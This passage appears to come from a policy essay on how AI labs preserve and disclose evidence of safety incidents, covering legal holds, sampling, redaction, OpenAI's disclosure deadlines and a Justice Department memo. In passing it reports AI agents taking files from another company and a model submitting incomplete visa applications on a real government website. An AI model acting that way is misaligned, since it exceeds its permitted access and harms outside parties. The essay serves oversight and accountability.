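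A narrower hold would have been enough for some of the publishers' questions, without requiring OpenAI to keep billions of conversations. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14% with 95% confidence. But a sample drawn only from surviving logs could underestimate the rate if users were more likely to delete chats that reproduced articles, so the publishers had a reasonable case for saving some deleted chats. Keeping a random sample of chats due for deletion would have corrected for this bias while affecting far fewer people.

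Random sampling is a bad way to preserve evidence of misconduct, because a case may depend on a few records. Anthropic's July search found its incidents in six of 141,006 runs. If the company had kept a random 1% of those runs, it would have had about a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of losing all six. A hold for a safety incident should instead cover every record from the relevant systems, accounts and dates. In OpenAI's case, that would have meant keeping all ExploitGym transcripts, the Artifactory storage, the identity logs and the messages of the staff involved, but not ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

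This makes the privacy objection much weaker for most internal incidents than it was in the Times case. Test transcripts usually contain little personal data. Staff messages contain much more, and files that agents took from another company may too, so both need tighter limits on who can read them.

Restricted access protected users from casual reading by OpenAI's staff, but the conversations they had asked to have deleted still existed. Stored data can leak, and another court can demand them. OpenAI also remained a party to the case while holding the evidence. For a safety incident, an outside evidence custodian could hold the encrypted records instead.

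Redaction suited the copyright dispute because the publishers needed to know what ChatGPT had written but did not need users' identities. However, removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail to be recognised.

In a misconduct case, the central question may be who acted, so blacking out the account that approved a deletion could remove the most important fact. The custodian could instead replace each name with a consistent code, such as "Engineer 4", and reveal the name only if the evidence requires it. The custodian should redact only a copy and link its hash to the original's in the custody record.

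### Voluntary deadlines and outside auditors

In September 2026, no broad US law required AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. OpenAI announced its own deadlines that month. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them, any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of three tracks:

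- OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice first.

Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This helps when a middle manager wants to suppress a finding, but not when senior leaders do. Legal and security obligations can also delay publication.

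The deadlines for simple cases are much shorter than California's 15 days, and the policy covers conduct that no state law would require OpenAI to report. But a reporting deadline cannot speed up the discovery of an incident. The earliest of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed with the new policy dated from the previous October, about 11 months earlier. Even a prompt report on an old incident may come after the supporting logs have expired, so a lab that makes such promises should place a legal hold when an employee first flags a case, before anyone chooses a track.

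The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary rules too. After Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

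*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord also calls for rigorous internal controls so that AI systems operate as planned and companies quickly detect and fix problems, according to the article. For investigations, the most valuable controls would be ones an auditor can test, for example by checking whether an administrator can delete a locked transcript.

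A Justice Department memo may give labs a stronger reason to keep records. The Department of Justice (2026) announced on 3 December how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors will consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed the AI system to do and what it did. The memo suggests that prosecutors ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. It also says prosecutors should test whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable.

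The memo creates no new duty and requires no particular method of record-keeping. It has influence because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and on what terms. A lab with good records of a serious incident might therefore get better treatment than one that cannot explain what its agents did.

Fear of lawsuits discourages labs from creating records. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026), Michael Celone and colleagues argue that companies write too few analyses of what caused an incident because plaintiffs can use them as evidence of fault. Preservation law does little to correct this because it generally requires companies to keep existing records, not to create new ones. A lab that never logs its agents' tool calls may have nothing to preserve when a dispute begins. Rules that specify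 which records to create, as the SEC's do for brokers, would remove the advantage of not keeping records, because every lab would have to keep the same potentially damaging evidence.
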